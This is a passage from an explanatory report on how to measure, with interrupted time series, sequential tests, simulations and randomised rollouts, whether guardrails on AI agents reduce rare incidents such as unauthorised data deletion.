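These figures are for a simple before-and-after comparison. An interrupted time series that also estimates a linear trend needs about four times as many incidents to detect a step change, assuming 24 weeks before and 24 weeks after. Difference-in-differences with an equally large comparison group needs about 1.7 times as many to detect a halving of the incident rate, if the comparison group's rate stays constant.

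### When one user supplies most of the incidents

The Poisson model assumes that incidents are independent. If the five Gmail failures came from only two faulty tasks, the chance that both fell before the guardrail is 25% rather than 3%. Incidents can be correlated from week to week, and they can also cluster within a user, a script or an attack campaign. An incident can also change the risk of later ones. For example, a user who loses files may become more careful. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis* makes the same point about patients in trials.

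Overdispersion means that counts vary more than the Poisson model allows. If incidents always come in pairs and the pairs are independent, the variance of the total is twice the Poisson variance. More generally,

variance factor = sum of squared cluster sizes ÷ number of incidents

Suppose that 30 of 50 incidents are unrelated and one attack campaign causes the other 20. The factor is (30 × 1² + 20²) ÷ 50 = 8.6, so the 50 incidents carry about as much information as six independent ones.

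The negative binomial model allows for this kind of variation by letting each user have a different underlying rate. For an average count of μ per user,

variance = μ × (1 + φμ)

where φ measures the overdispersion. When φ is zero, the model is the same as Poisson. Sun, Amoafo and Qu (2026), in *An Empirical Method for Analyzing Count Data*, simulated patients with low blood sugar at night. In their most extreme case, which they based on real data, the average was 0.5 episodes and φ was 14. The variance is then eight times the Poisson variance, and 86% of patients have no episodes, compared with 61% under the Poisson model.

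Ignoring overdispersion can leave a study far too small. The asthma trial discussed in *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma* planned for at least 222 patients using a Poisson model. The variance was more than twice what that model assumes, so the trial would have needed over 444. With a negative binomial model, the required number was 524 to 600. Besides the effect size, such a calculation needs the event rate without treatment and the overdispersion (*Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates*, 2026). A company can estimate both from its logs before it switches on the guardrail.

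Negative binomial regression can become unstable when events are very rare. In a trial of two insulins that Sun and colleagues re-analysed, one group had 9 severe episodes in the second half of the year and the other had 2, a raw rate ratio of 4.6. After adjustment for two patient characteristics, the negative binomial estimate was 8.8, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 67. Even without adjustment, an earlier period with 7 and 4 episodes gave a ratio of 1.8, with an interval from 0.4 to 7.7.

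Sun and colleagues propose dividing total events by total exposure and using the variation between patients to estimate the uncertainty. They suggest leaving out adjustments when events are extremely rare. A company could do the same with customers in place of patients, but the interval will still be unreliable if only two or three customers had any incidents.

### Pooling types of incident

A company with few incidents of each type can analyse the types together. In a multilevel model, each type has its own effect, but the model pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average. On a logarithmic scale, a simple version is

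pooled estimate = w × type's own estimate + (1 − w) × overall estimate

The weight w on a type's own estimate is the variance of the true effects between types, divided by the sum of that variance and the type's own sampling variance. Suppose deletions fall from 8 to 2, a 75% reduction, while the overall reduction is 30%. If the analyst assumes that true effects vary little between types, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale, the pooled estimate for deletions is a 39% reduction. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 63%. The analyst can tell from the data which assumption is better only if there are many types.

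Waken and colleagues tested a multilevel interrupted time series on simulated data with nine series of 60 time points. Its typical error for subgroups was up to 20% lower than that of separate models. At the largest effect size, it detected true differences between subgroups 73 to 79% of the time, compared with 40 to 43% for separate models. But it also produced false differences in about 3 to 4% of comparisons, while separate models produced almost none. It was no better at detecting the overall effect.

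The model also did worse for some individual series when the real pattern of effects did not match its structure. With few subgroups, the results depend heavily on the prior for how much the effects vary. Waken and colleagues pooled groups of people rather than types of incident, and their main simulations used normally distributed data, so the gains for rare incidents could differ. If a guardrail checks only deletions, the analysis should not pool its effects on deletions and wrongly sent emails, because pooling would make the guardrail look weaker on deletions and make it appear to reduce wrongly sent emails, which it never checks.

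### What a prior can add

The choice of prior also matters when there are no incidents. After 10,000 sessions without one, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1 per 10,000. Another common default, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.5 per 10,000. Analysts describe both priors as noninformative, yet one estimate is twice the other. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends a prior based on what people already know.

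Suppose similar guarded products had 2 incidents in 10,000 sessions. If the company gives those sessions the same weight as its own, the combined estimate is 2 in 20,000, or 1 per 10,000. This is reasonable only if the products carry similar risks. If the other products are used for safer work, the estimate is too low, and the company cannot tell from its own count of zero. The company should write down the prior before the switch and also show the result with a sceptical prior centred on no effect.

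### Counting milder incidents

Milder incidents are often more common than serious ones. A company with 5 cases of data loss might have 100 unauthorised deletions, most of which somebody reversed in time. These deletions are precursors, events that can lead to the harm the company cares about. Counting them gives much more power, but

harm = number of precursors × share that lead to harm

Suppose the guardrail halves unauthorised deletions from 100 to 50 but blocks mainly the ones that users would have reversed anyway. The share that causes data loss could then rise from 5% to 10%, leaving 5 losses in each period. From the precursor count, the company would infer that harm had halved when it had not changed. It could easily miss the rise in the share, because chance alone would produce such a rise about one time in five.

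A precursor can stand in for harm only if most of the harm results from it and the guardrail doesn't change the share of precursors that lead to harm. The company also has to detect precursors equally well before and after it introduces the guardrail, which rules out counting blocked attempts.

Earlier data can help the company choose a precursor. If data loss rose and fell with unauthorised deletions across customers and months, deletions are a better choice than an event that is only frequent. But even a strong correlation does not show that a guardrail that reduces deletions will also reduce data loss. The company should group precursors by what the agent could have damaged, report serious harm separately, and describe the main result as a reduction in precursors.

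### Checking the log every week

A company that tests its data every week and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has many chances to get a false positive. Vaccine safety researchers have the same problem, because they test repeatedly to find dangerous side effects quickly. Many use the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT). Kulldorff and Silva (2015) explain and extend this test in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*.

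At each look, the analyst compares the number of events so far, c, with the number expected at the old rate, μ. If c is larger than μ, the test statistic is

log-likelihood ratio = (μ − c) + c × ln(c ÷ μ)

This statistic measures how much better the data fit the most likely higher rate than the old rate. The analyst declares a signal if it reaches a critical value, chosen in advance so that, if the rate has not changed, the chance of a false signal over the whole monitoring period is at most 5%.

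Suppose a company plans to monitor until the old rate would have produced 10 incidents, and requires at least 3 incidents for a signal. The critical value is 3.06. After a few weeks, the old rate would have produced 2 incidents, but there have been 6. The statistic is (2 − 6) + 6 × ln(3) = 2.59, so there is no signal, although a single test would give p = 0.017. A seventh incident would raise the statistic to 3.77 and trigger a signal.

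Requiring a few events before a signal reduces early false alarms and can also increase the test's power. Kulldorff and Silva calculated that, when the true risk doubles and monitoring can last until 20 expected events, raising the minimum from 1 event to 6 increases power from 92.1% to 94.8% and slightly shortens the average time to a signal. They consider a minimum of 3 to 6 reasonable.

In this form, the test detects an increase in harm, so a company could use it to find a guardrail that backfires. To detect a benefit, the analyst has to reverse the test and calculate new critical values. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation that is easy to adapt. The analyst generates counts for every planned look assuming no effect, records the largest value of the statistic in each run, and chooses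 a critical value that this largest value exceeds in at most 5% of runs.

*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied MaxSPRT to past data, simulating monthly checks. For adults aged 18 to 39, the test signalled an increase in myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, in September 2021. The signal after a first mRNA dose was based on 11 cases, about seven times the expected rate. The Korean authorities recognised the link in March 2022. The test found no signal for an intestinal condition that vaccines should not affect. However, reports from other countries may have made Korean doctors more likely to diagnose myocarditis.

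### What sequential tests do not correct

MaxSPRT corrects for repeated looks but not for a poor comparison. Schuemie and colleagues tested it on 93 outcomes that a flu vaccine should not cause, looking at the data nine times and comparing vaccinated people with rates from the previous year. The share of false signals should have been 5%:

| Correction | False signals |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
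| MaxSPRT | 18.3% |
| Calibration on outcomes the vaccine cannot affect | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

Calibration uses the false effects found for those outcomes to estimate how far off the comparison tends to be. It typically needs 50 to 100 such outcomes, more than most companies will have.

Even the researchers who built the American vaccine monitoring system had trouble with a changing baseline. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes a trial run in which an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement. This happened because recorded seizures had been rising over time, probably as data collection improved.

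The standard version of MaxSPRT also treats the old rate as known exactly. If a company has less than five times as much earlier data as it plans to collect, Silva and Maro (2026) recommend a version that allows for uncertainty in that rate, in *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*. A company with 24 weeks of logs before the switch and 24 after would need that version.

Later corrections to the data can also undermine a signal. In an example from Silva and Maro, four events have occurred, each with a one-third chance of falling in the period after vaccination if the vaccine is harmless. A signal requires all four to fall in that period, which would happen by chance 1.2% of the time. If someone later finds that one event belonged to the other period, only three of the four remain, and chance would produce at least that many 11% of the time. They suggest estimating how many events might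 be reclassified and raising the threshold accordingly. A company could base that estimate on how often reviewers have changed incident labels.

### Reporting an uncertain result

Suppose a company finds 9 incidents in 10,000 sessions before a guardrail and 4 in 10,000 after it. It should not announce a 56% reduction, and it should not say that the guardrail had no effect just because the result isn't significant (p = 0.27). A better report would say:

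Incidents fell from 9 to 4 per 10,000 sessions, and no customer had more than one. The estimated reduction is 56%, but the 95% interval runs from a 90% reduction to a 59% increase. This assumes that incidents were independent and that nothing else changed.

The company should also report any trend or model update that could explain the fall in incidents, and say how much more data it needs. At this incident rate, a study with 80% power to detect a halving would need about 54,000 sessions from before the guardrail was switched on and as many from after.

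It may still make sense to keep the guardrail. If it has few drawbacks and a single incident could destroy a production database, the company does not need to be 95% sure that it works. But if it blocks a lot of useful work, the same result is a weak reason to keep it. The report should describe the drawbacks alongside the interval, and state how large a reduction in incidents would make the guardrail worth keeping.

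## How often do these methods give the right answer?

In ordinary use the true effect is unknown, so nobody can tell whether an estimate was right. Researchers therefore test the methods in cases where they know the answer. They either compare a quasi-experiment with a randomised trial of the same intervention, or add a known effect to real data and check whether the method estimates it correctly.

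### Replacing a trial's control group

Researchers compare a method with a trial by setting aside the trial's randomised control group and estimating the effect again from past data or an outside comparison group.

Robert LaLonde published the first well-known comparison of this kind in 1986. The National Supported Work Demonstration had offered job training at random, and LaLonde replaced its control group with people from national surveys. *Testing the Validity of the Single Interrupted Time Series Design* (Baicker and Svoronos, 2019) reports that the resulting estimates were far from the trial's, even after adjustment for age, education and race. Adjusting for earlier earnings helped somewhat, but LaLonde concluded that statistical corrections could not replace a trial.

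Critics blamed the comparison group, because the people in the surveys lived in different places from the trainees and most did not need a programme for people without basic job skills. In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba matched trainees to more similar people and came much closer to the trial's result. Smith and Todd later showed that this success depended heavily on which characteristics and people the analyst used.

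### A time series with the wrong sign

Baicker and Svoronos tested an interrupted time series against the results of a lottery. In 2008 Oregon offered places in Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, to 30,000 people drawn from a waiting list of 90,000. Among 24,646 people in the Portland area, winning the lottery raised emergency department visits by 0.10 per person, or 10%, over about 19 months.

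Baicker and Svoronos then used only the winners' data, as an analyst without a control group would have to. They had 72 fortnights, 31 of them from before the lottery:

| Method | Estimated effect on visits per person |
|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | +0.10 |
| Simple before-and-after comparison | +0.04 |
| Interrupted time series | −0.28 |
| The same, adjusted for flu cases | −0.29 |
| The same, with each group's own notification date | −0.23 |
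| The same, with the sign-up period modelled separately | −0.07 (not significant) |

Oregon would have concluded that insurance cut emergency visits by more than a quarter, when it had increased them.

The projected trend caused most of the error. The fitted line rose from 0.021 visits per person per fortnight in January 2007 to 0.029 at the time of the lottery. It would have reached 0.038 by September 2009, but the fitted rate for that month was 0.026. Almost 90% of the estimated fall comes from the change in slope, and the rest from a small drop at the start of the post-lottery period.

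The trend was probably misleading because of who joined the lottery. Sign-up began in January 2008, and hospitals may have encouraged emergency patients to apply. People who had recently been ill would then be overrepresented among the winners, and would have made fewer visits over time anyway. Economists call this problem Ashenfelter's dip, after the fall in earnings that often precedes job training. It is a form of regression to the mean, and it can bias a time series more than a before-and-after comparison. Both methods use a starting level that is too high, but the time series also assumes that the rise would have continued.

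A company could repeat Oregon's mistake if customers ask for a guardrail when their agents start causing more incidents. A comparison group without the guardrail would help only if it had the same temporary rise in incidents.

### Eight agreements out of nine

Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues (2015) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable*. They looked for trials that randomised whole clinics, hospitals or care homes and recorded outcomes repeatedly. From 89 potentially usable trials they obtained 19 data sets, eight of which were suitable. One trial tested two interventions, which made nine comparisons in total. The 95% confidence intervals from the trial and the time series overlapped in eight of the nine.

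The methods clearly succeeded in the case of an electronic alert that told doctors when a patient's record was missing a diagnosis. The number of diagnoses doctors recorded jumped at once, and every method gave a similar estimate. The time series also showed the effect fading, which the usual comparison of averages would not have shown.

Overlapping intervals are a lenient test, though. Only four of the trials had at least six time points on each side of the change, and the intervals from shorter series were often so wide that they would have overlapped with almost anything. Even among the four longer series, one "agreement" would have led to opposite decisions. This trial tested whether special chest pain units in hospitals reduced admissions:

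| Method | Change in share of patients admitted, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised comparison | +1.5 | −2.7 to 5.8 |
| Time series, hospitals with the units only | −5.2 | −9.0 to −1.3 |
| Time series of the difference between the groups | −8.1 | −14.6 to −1.6 |

A manager would have seen no benefit in the first row and a clear benefit in the second. Fretheim and colleagues point out that admissions were already rising in one group and falling in the other before the units opened, which the randomised comparison did not account for. The time series may therefore be closer to the truth here, but nobody can be sure.

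Baicker and Svoronos propose a stricter test. The difference between the two estimates is large enough to matter if people would consider a programme successful for changing the outcome by that much. By that standard, a gap of 6.7 percentage points in hospital admissions is hard to call agreement.

In the one comparison where the intervals did not overlap, doctors received short educational messages with their diabetes patients' test results. The share of tests that met a blood sugar target had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began. The same thing happened among doctors who received no messages, and Fretheim and colleagues never found out why. An analyst without that control group would have wrongly credited the messages, whereas subtracting the control group's results gave the right answer. That control group was randomised, however, so a comparison with a company's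 customers who don't have the guardrail would probably correct such an error less well.

### Facebook's advertising logs

The evidence from data most like session logs comes from advertising. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) uses 663 randomised experiments on Facebook, with a median of 7.3 million users each. In every experiment, a control group could not see the advertiser's campaign. In the test group, 77% of users saw at least one of the campaign's ads.

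The researchers imitated a study without a trial by dropping the control group and comparing users in the test group who saw an ad with those who did not. They used two methods to adjust for more than 5,000 characteristics, including age, interests, recent activity and Facebook's prediction of how likely the user was to respond. Matching compares people with a similar estimated chance of seeing the ad. Double machine learning fits flexible models of both the chance of seeing the ad and the outcome, and corrects for errors these models tend to introduce.

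These are the median estimates of how much the ads increased each outcome:

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For purchases, the median estimate was almost five times the trial's with the better method and about thirteen times with the other. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), an earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments, found similar results. In half of the experiments, every method tested was off by a factor of three for purchases.

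Both groups used Facebook at the same time, and Facebook measured their outcomes in the same way, so the objection LaLonde's critics raised, that the comparison group came from somewhere else, does not explain these errors. They arose because Facebook's auction chose who would see each ad, partly by predicting who would respond. Gordon and colleagues consider this a data problem more than a modelling problem. Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and usually does not keep the details that determined the winner.

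Neither study tested interrupted time series, difference-in-differences or synthetic control, so the figures are not error rates for those methods. They are, however, a reason for caution when comparing sessions in which a guardrail intervened with sessions in which it did not, or users who chose a guardrail with users who declined it. In both comparisons, something related to risk determined which group a session fell into, and adjusting for many user characteristics may not correct for that. The company should at least store the guardrail's risk score for every action, including those the guardrail allowed.

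The verdicts differ largely because the treatments were assigned in different ways. Fretheim and colleagues used trials, so no clinic received the intervention because it had just had a bad month. In Oregon, people probably joined the lottery partly because they were ill, and on Facebook an algorithm picked likely buyers. A guardrail that reaches customers on a fixed schedule is more like the clinic trials, while one that customers request, or that the company gives to its riskiest accounts, is more like Oregon. Scale may matter too. Baicker and Svoronos suggest that a change inside one clinic is easier to study than a statewide policy, because fewer outside events interfere and the analyst can identify more of them.

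### Planting a known effect

Few companies will have a trial to compare with, but any company with old logs can do the second kind of check. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) did it in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model*, using opioid deaths in the 50 American states from 1999 to 2016. They picked 1, 5, 15 or 30 states at random, gave each an invented law with a random start date, and changed the later death rates by 5%, 15% or 25%. The full effect either came at once or built up over three years. They generated 5,000 data sets for each setting and analysed them with common statistical models.

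A 5% change, which amounts to about 700 deaths nationally, was almost impossible to detect. The linear models found it in the right direction 4 to 11% of the time. Chance alone would have done so 2.5% of the time. The models did better with the largest effect and 30 states:

| Model | False alarms when the law did nothing | Detection of a 25% effect in 30 states |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way fixed effects | 9 to 17% with clustered errors | 27% |
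| The same, with a separate trend for each state | Mostly below 40% | 41% |
| Autoregressive | 4 to 6% | 73% |

The false alarm rates in the first and last rows are for cases where at least five states had the law. Without clustering, the false alarm rate for two-way fixed effects reached 67% in the worst setting. Griffin and colleagues adjusted each model to have a false alarm rate of exactly 5% before comparing detection rates. Otherwise, a model that understates uncertainty would have appeared good at detecting effects.

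Weighting the states by population, which is common in policy research, also biased the estimates from two-way fixed effects. When a law reduced deaths by 5%, the smallest effect tested, the average estimate was a slight increase. Without the weights, the bias almost disappeared.

When a study has little chance of detecting an effect, even its significant results are misleading. Suppose a method has a 10% chance of detecting a real effect and its errors follow a normal distribution. An estimate must then be at least about three times the size of the true effect to be significant, and the significant estimates average almost four times its size. About one in twenty of these has the wrong sign. If a guardrail prevents 5% of incidents, it would seem to prevent almost 20% in a typical significant result. If companies publish only significant results, readers will see mostly exaggerated effects.

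Griffin and colleagues recommend the autoregressive model, but the effects of the laws they simulated eventually became constant. Griswold and colleagues used death rates from the same years to compare seven methods on effects that grew, faded, disappeared after a while or followed no regular path. The autoregressive methods gave less variable estimates than others but understated their uncertainty, and the difference-in-differences methods performed poorly when effects changed direction. A guardrail's effect could easily change direction if the company tunes the rules for two months and users then find ways around them. So the best method in one simulation may not be the best for a guardrail.

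### Testing the method on the company's own logs

Stone, Schuler and colleagues (2025), in *Choosing an analytic approach*, suggest using simulations to choose between methods that both seem suitable. Griffin and colleagues have published an R package, OPTIC.simRM, that runs their test on other repeated measurements. A company can also write its own version:

1. Take a long stretch of logs from before the guardrail existed.
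2. Pick a false start date, and pick the customers who will "receive" the guardrail.
3. After that date, delete each of those customers' incidents with a probability of, say, 30%.
4. Run the planned analysis and record the estimate, its interval and whether it is significant.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times with different dates, customers and deletions, and do the same with no deletions at all.

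The runs without deletions give the false alarm rate. The others show how often the method detects a 30% reduction, whether its estimates are right on average, and how often its intervals contain 30%.

Suppose the log has about 60 incidents in each period, and incident counts vary twice as much as a Poisson model assumes. A company that compares the two periods with an ordinary Poisson test would get roughly these results (the log is invented, and the percentages are calculated from it):

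| Planted reduction | Significant at the usual threshold | Significant at a corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% (rises and falls) | 5% (rises and falls) |
| 30% | 44% | 23% |
| 50% | 81% | 60% |

In the first row, the test gives more than three times as many false alarms as it should. The company can fix this by requiring an estimate to be at least 2.8 reported standard errors from zero, rather than 1.96. With that threshold, the test would miss a 30% reduction about three times out of four, so the company can wait for more data before drawing conclusions.

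The exercise is more realistic if the false start dates follow the same rule as the real one. Griffin and colleagues chose states at random, so their simulation has no confounding and tests the methods under favourable conditions. A company that adds guardrails after bad weeks should place the false start dates after bad weeks too. The runs with no planted effect would then show any false fall caused by regression to the mean.

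Second, the deletions should resemble what the guardrail would do. In the log with 30 unrelated incidents and one attack campaign that caused 20 more, deleting each incident independently with probability one half leaves 25 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If the guardrail is instead equally likely to stop the whole campaign or miss it, the average is still 25 but the standard deviation is about 10. Deleting incidents independently would therefore make the guardrail's effect look much easier to measure than it is.

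The exercise doesn't test for anything that isn't in the old logs, such as a new model introduced on the day of the real switch. It also leaves out what agents do after a block. Passing does show that a method can handle the ordinary noise in the company's data, which many common methods cannot.

### When several methods agree

Analysts often support a result by showing that a second method gives the same answer. A study of an AI writing tool on the petition site Change.org shows how much this agreement adds to the evidence. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access to the tool for eleven weeks from October 2023, while Australia did not. Corpus and colleagues collected 1.5 million petitions and used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of access. They estimated that it made the median petition 54 words longer, an increase of 49%, and made petitions more alike. They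 found no clear evidence that it helped petitions succeed. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points (95% interval: a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3).

Two further analyses gave similar results. One followed people who had written petitions both before and after the tool arrived, which makes it unlikely that a change in who wrote petitions explains the result. The other added New Zealand and India to the donors in the synthetic control, which makes the result less dependent on Australia.

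Neither analysis would remove an error that all of them share, which is also the problem with several controls exposed to the same event. For any set of methods,

estimate = true effect + error shared by all the methods + the method's own error

If the estimates are close together, the methods' own errors are probably small, but the error they share could still be large. To take an invented example, if Change.org had also started showing petitions to fewer people in the three countries that October, all the analyses would have counted the resulting loss of comments as an effect of the tool. According to Stone and colleagues, methods for evaluating policies commonly assume that no unobserved factor changes along with the policy, and that nobody reacts before it starts.

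In Oregon, for example, all four versions of the time series analysis estimated an effect in the wrong direction, and three of the estimates were statistically significant. Their agreement was misleading because each version projected a trend that the lottery's applicants had distorted.

A second method is most useful if it would fail for a different reason than the first. For a guardrail on deletions, one method compares customers with and without the guardrail, and another compares deletions with reporting errors in the same deployment. These methods have different weaknesses, so if both give a reduction of about 30%, that is better evidence than agreement between two ways of weighting the same unguarded customers.

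### Plans, placebo tests and independent analysts

The Oregon team had a reasonable case for every version of its model, but the estimates ranged from −0.07 to −0.29. Writing the analysis plan before anyone sees the results stops an analyst from choosing among such estimates. For a guardrail, the plan should specify the definition of an incident, the start date, which customers and weeks to leave out, the main model, and the smallest reduction that would justify the guardrail's cost.

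If a study's plan has to change, the report should say where it changed. Corpus and colleagues registered their difference-in-differences analysis in advance and said that they added the analysis of similarity between petitions later. Fretheim and colleagues published their protocol and listed their departures from it, such as dropping a planned analysis of individual patients. They also covered the results in the original articles with sticky notes until they had finished their own analyses.

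The plan should include placebo tests and say what happens if one fails. In Oregon, one such test would have given a clear warning. Baicker and Svoronos tested each possible date in the series for a sudden change, and the strongest came on 31 December 2007, just before sign-up began, rather than at the lottery in March. Further tests found 11 significant breaks before the lottery and six after it. A company should not rely on a straight projection if its incident rate changes more sharply at some earlier date than on the day of the switch. If an analyst keeps adjusting the model until the test passes, the test becomes part of the fitting and is no longer an independent check.

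Reporting every planned specification also reveals fragile results that would seem certain if published alone. For example, Baicker and Svoronos fitted the same model to Oregon's yearly emergency visits, with 2008 as the start. The estimated changes were large and highly significant with data up to 2010, but were no longer significant with three more years of data.

Someone other than the guardrail's builders should analyse the logs. Deng designed Governor, tuned its rules and evaluated it, and Anthropic's published comparisons of auto mode are evaluations of its own product. This doesn't make the results wrong, but builders have more reason than outsiders to stop checking once a result is favourable. The builders should explain the log's fields and supply the rollout dates, but leave the choice of outcome measure and statistical model to others.

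A company can go further and test its analysts without telling them the answers. It could give them ten versions of the log, all with the guardrail's own records removed. One would be the real log, and the others would be old logs with planted reductions of different sizes, including none. If the analysts recover the planted reductions, their estimate for the real log deserves more trust. The company would also find out before publishing if they report a large effect where none was planted.

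Outside analysts are more independent but often lack the data. Gordon and colleagues, who analysed the 663 experiments, were two university researchers and an employee of Meta, Facebook's parent company, and they used more detailed records than most advertisers can get. To evaluate a guardrail, outsiders would need the same records as the company's own analysts, including sessions without incidents, and a sample of sessions that they could label themselves. They would also need permission to publish an unfavourable result.

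## When should a guardrail be randomised instead?

A company that has not yet switched on its guardrail can randomly choose which customers get it. Any pre-existing differences between the two groups, including ones nobody recorded, are then due to chance, which the confidence interval accounts for. The company therefore doesn't have to assume that there is no unmeasured confounding.

Randomising live agent sessions is practical. Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, picks the main model at random for each session of its public agent service. The service handled 160,480 tasks in one week. The published rankings cover only main models so far, but Arena plans to extend the method to other parts of the agent, which could include a guardrail.

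### Objections and replies

The main objection to randomising is that some people go without protection the company could have given them. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, argue that researchers can't justify making people wait for the sake of a study unless there is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about the benefit. Many guardrails meet that condition, because blocks can themselves do damage and few companies have measured their guardrails' effect on harm. A rule that stops agents from wiping production databases probably doesn't meet it, so the company should enforce that rule everywhere and randomise only its other guardrails.

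Some people object to randomly comparing two harmless policies, even when they would accept either one for everyone and nobody knows which is better. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* calls this the "A/B illusion". It also notes that social media users rarely know about such tests and do not consent to them. Consent matters more in a guardrail trial, because a customer can lose a database.

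A company can limit the harm from randomising by withholding the guardrail from only a small group, called a holdout, for a while. Meta delays enforcement on a small share of the content that breaks its rules, to measure what enforcement achieves. It still acts within seven days, and never delays action on severe violations such as child exploitation. A company that deploys agents can also exempt severe cases, but it often can't act late as Meta does, because an agent may do something irreversible, such as permanently deleting a file.

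The best size for a holdout depends on the number of sessions available. These invented figures assume 10 incidents per 10,000 unguarded sessions, a guardrail that halves them, and 80% power:

| Share of sessions held out | Total sessions needed | Sessions held out | Preventable incidents in the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98,000 | 49,000 | 25 |
| 10% | 200,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| 5% | 361,000 | 18,000 | 9 |
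| 1% | 1,670,000 | 16,700 | 8 |

Reducing the holdout from half of sessions to a tenth spares customers about 15 incidents but doubles the length of the study. Reducing it further spares very few more, because the study needs at least 16 incidents in sessions without the guardrail, however many sessions have it.

A stopping rule can end the holdout early. If the guardrail had no effect, each incident would have a one in ten chance of falling in a 10% holdout, and at least four of the first six would fall there only about 0.1% of the time. If that happens, the company can turn the guardrail on for everyone. It has to set the limit in advance and allow for repeated checks. Studies that stop early also tend to exaggerate the benefit.

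A law or an emergency may require a guardrail everywhere at once. The company can still randomise between two versions that meet the requirement and that it believes are equally safe. But if incidents would be 10 per 10,000 without a guardrail, 6 with one version and 5 with the other, the trial estimates only the difference of 1 between the versions, not the reduction of 4 or 5 from having a guardrail.

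A study without randomisation needs at least as many incidents as a randomised trial, and often several times more, so the rarity of incidents is a weaker argument against randomising than it seems. Shared repositories are a more serious problem, and the company has to randomise whole organisations or periods of time instead of sessions.

### Random order of rollout

Many companies introduce a guardrail in stages anyway, because they can't support every customer on the same day, and they can randomise the order. This makes the rollout a stepped wedge trial, in which every group eventually receives the measure, starting at a randomly assigned time. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, consider the design particularly suitable for measures that people expect to do more good than harm. Hargreaves and colleagues are more cautious, and find it most convincing when a rollout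 is staged for practical reasons, not when researchers create the delay.

When groups get the guardrail in a random order, parallel trends holds on average by design. However, guarded sessions still come later on average than unguarded ones, so a falling trend can look like an effect of the guardrail. Hargreaves and colleagues distinguish "vertical" comparisons, between guarded and waiting groups in the same period, from "horizontal" ones, before and after the switch within a group. The vertical comparisons preserve the randomisation, so the analyst should mainly use the weeks in which some groups have the guardrail and others are still waiting.

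A random order does not protect against the wrong model. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, examined the usual model, which assumes that the full effect appears at once. Suppose six groups start one month apart, and half of the random variation in a group's monthly rate comes from lasting differences between groups. By their formula,

estimate = 0.69 × effect in month 1 + 0.37 × month 2 + 0.14 × month 3 − 0.02 × month 4 − 0.09 × month 5 − 0.09 × month 6

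If a hypothetical guardrail does nothing for the first three months after each group's start and then prevents 6 incidents per 10,000, the model estimates that it causes 1.2 per 10,000. As in a non-random rollout, the remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each month since the group's start and average those effects.

Random timing can also make the estimate more precise. Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole of the earlier gap between the groups. If chance set the order, that gap is zero on average, so the analyst can subtract any fraction β of it without causing bias:

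estimate = later difference − β × earlier difference

In *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2021) choose the β that minimises the variance of the estimate. If customers' rates before and after the guardrail have a correlation of 0.2 and equal variance, the best β is 0.2, and difference-in-differences (β = 1) gives an estimate with 1.7 times the variance.

The method has been applied to a training programme that reached Chicago police officers in random order. Its standard errors were 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than those from Callaway and Sant'Anna's older method. It ruled out falls in complaints of more than 13%, while the older method ruled out only falls of more than 33%. The original study had reported large falls in complaints, but its analysis contained a statistical error despite the randomisation.

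### Switching on and off

In a switchback experiment, the company turns the guardrail on and off for a whole deployment in randomly chosen blocks of time. Agents that share a repository then always have the same setting. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, cite early switchback studies that alternated the diets of dairy cows. Online marketplaces now use the design so that two pricing schemes never run at the same time.

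The main danger is carryover from one block to the next. An agent may save a faulty script while the guardrail is off and run it after the guardrail is back on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the long-run rate is 10 incidents per 10,000 without the guardrail and 6 with it, but that the rate is 8 for the first two days after each change. In a week that starts with a change, the average is then 9.4 with the guardrail off and 6.6 with it on, so the guardrail seems to prevent about 2.9 incidents per 10,000 instead of 4. If the company changed the setting every day, the rate would always be 8 and the measured effect would be zero.

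A burn-in period remedies this by dropping the data from just after each change. In the example, dropping two days gives the correct answer of 4. Hu and Wager show that with carryover and no burn-in, halving the error of a standard switchback takes at least eight times as much data, compared with four times when there is no carryover. A burn-in brings this almost back to four. Their result assumes that the influence of earlier settings fades quickly, which would be false if the faulty script stayed in use for months.

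A switchback produces many observations but few independent assignments, as *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) points out. Twenty-four weekly blocks give only 24 assignments, even if they contain a million sessions. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) recommends running the design on several units and combining the results. The company should keep the schedule private, because users who know it could save their risky tasks for unguarded weeks.

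### Random choice at each decision

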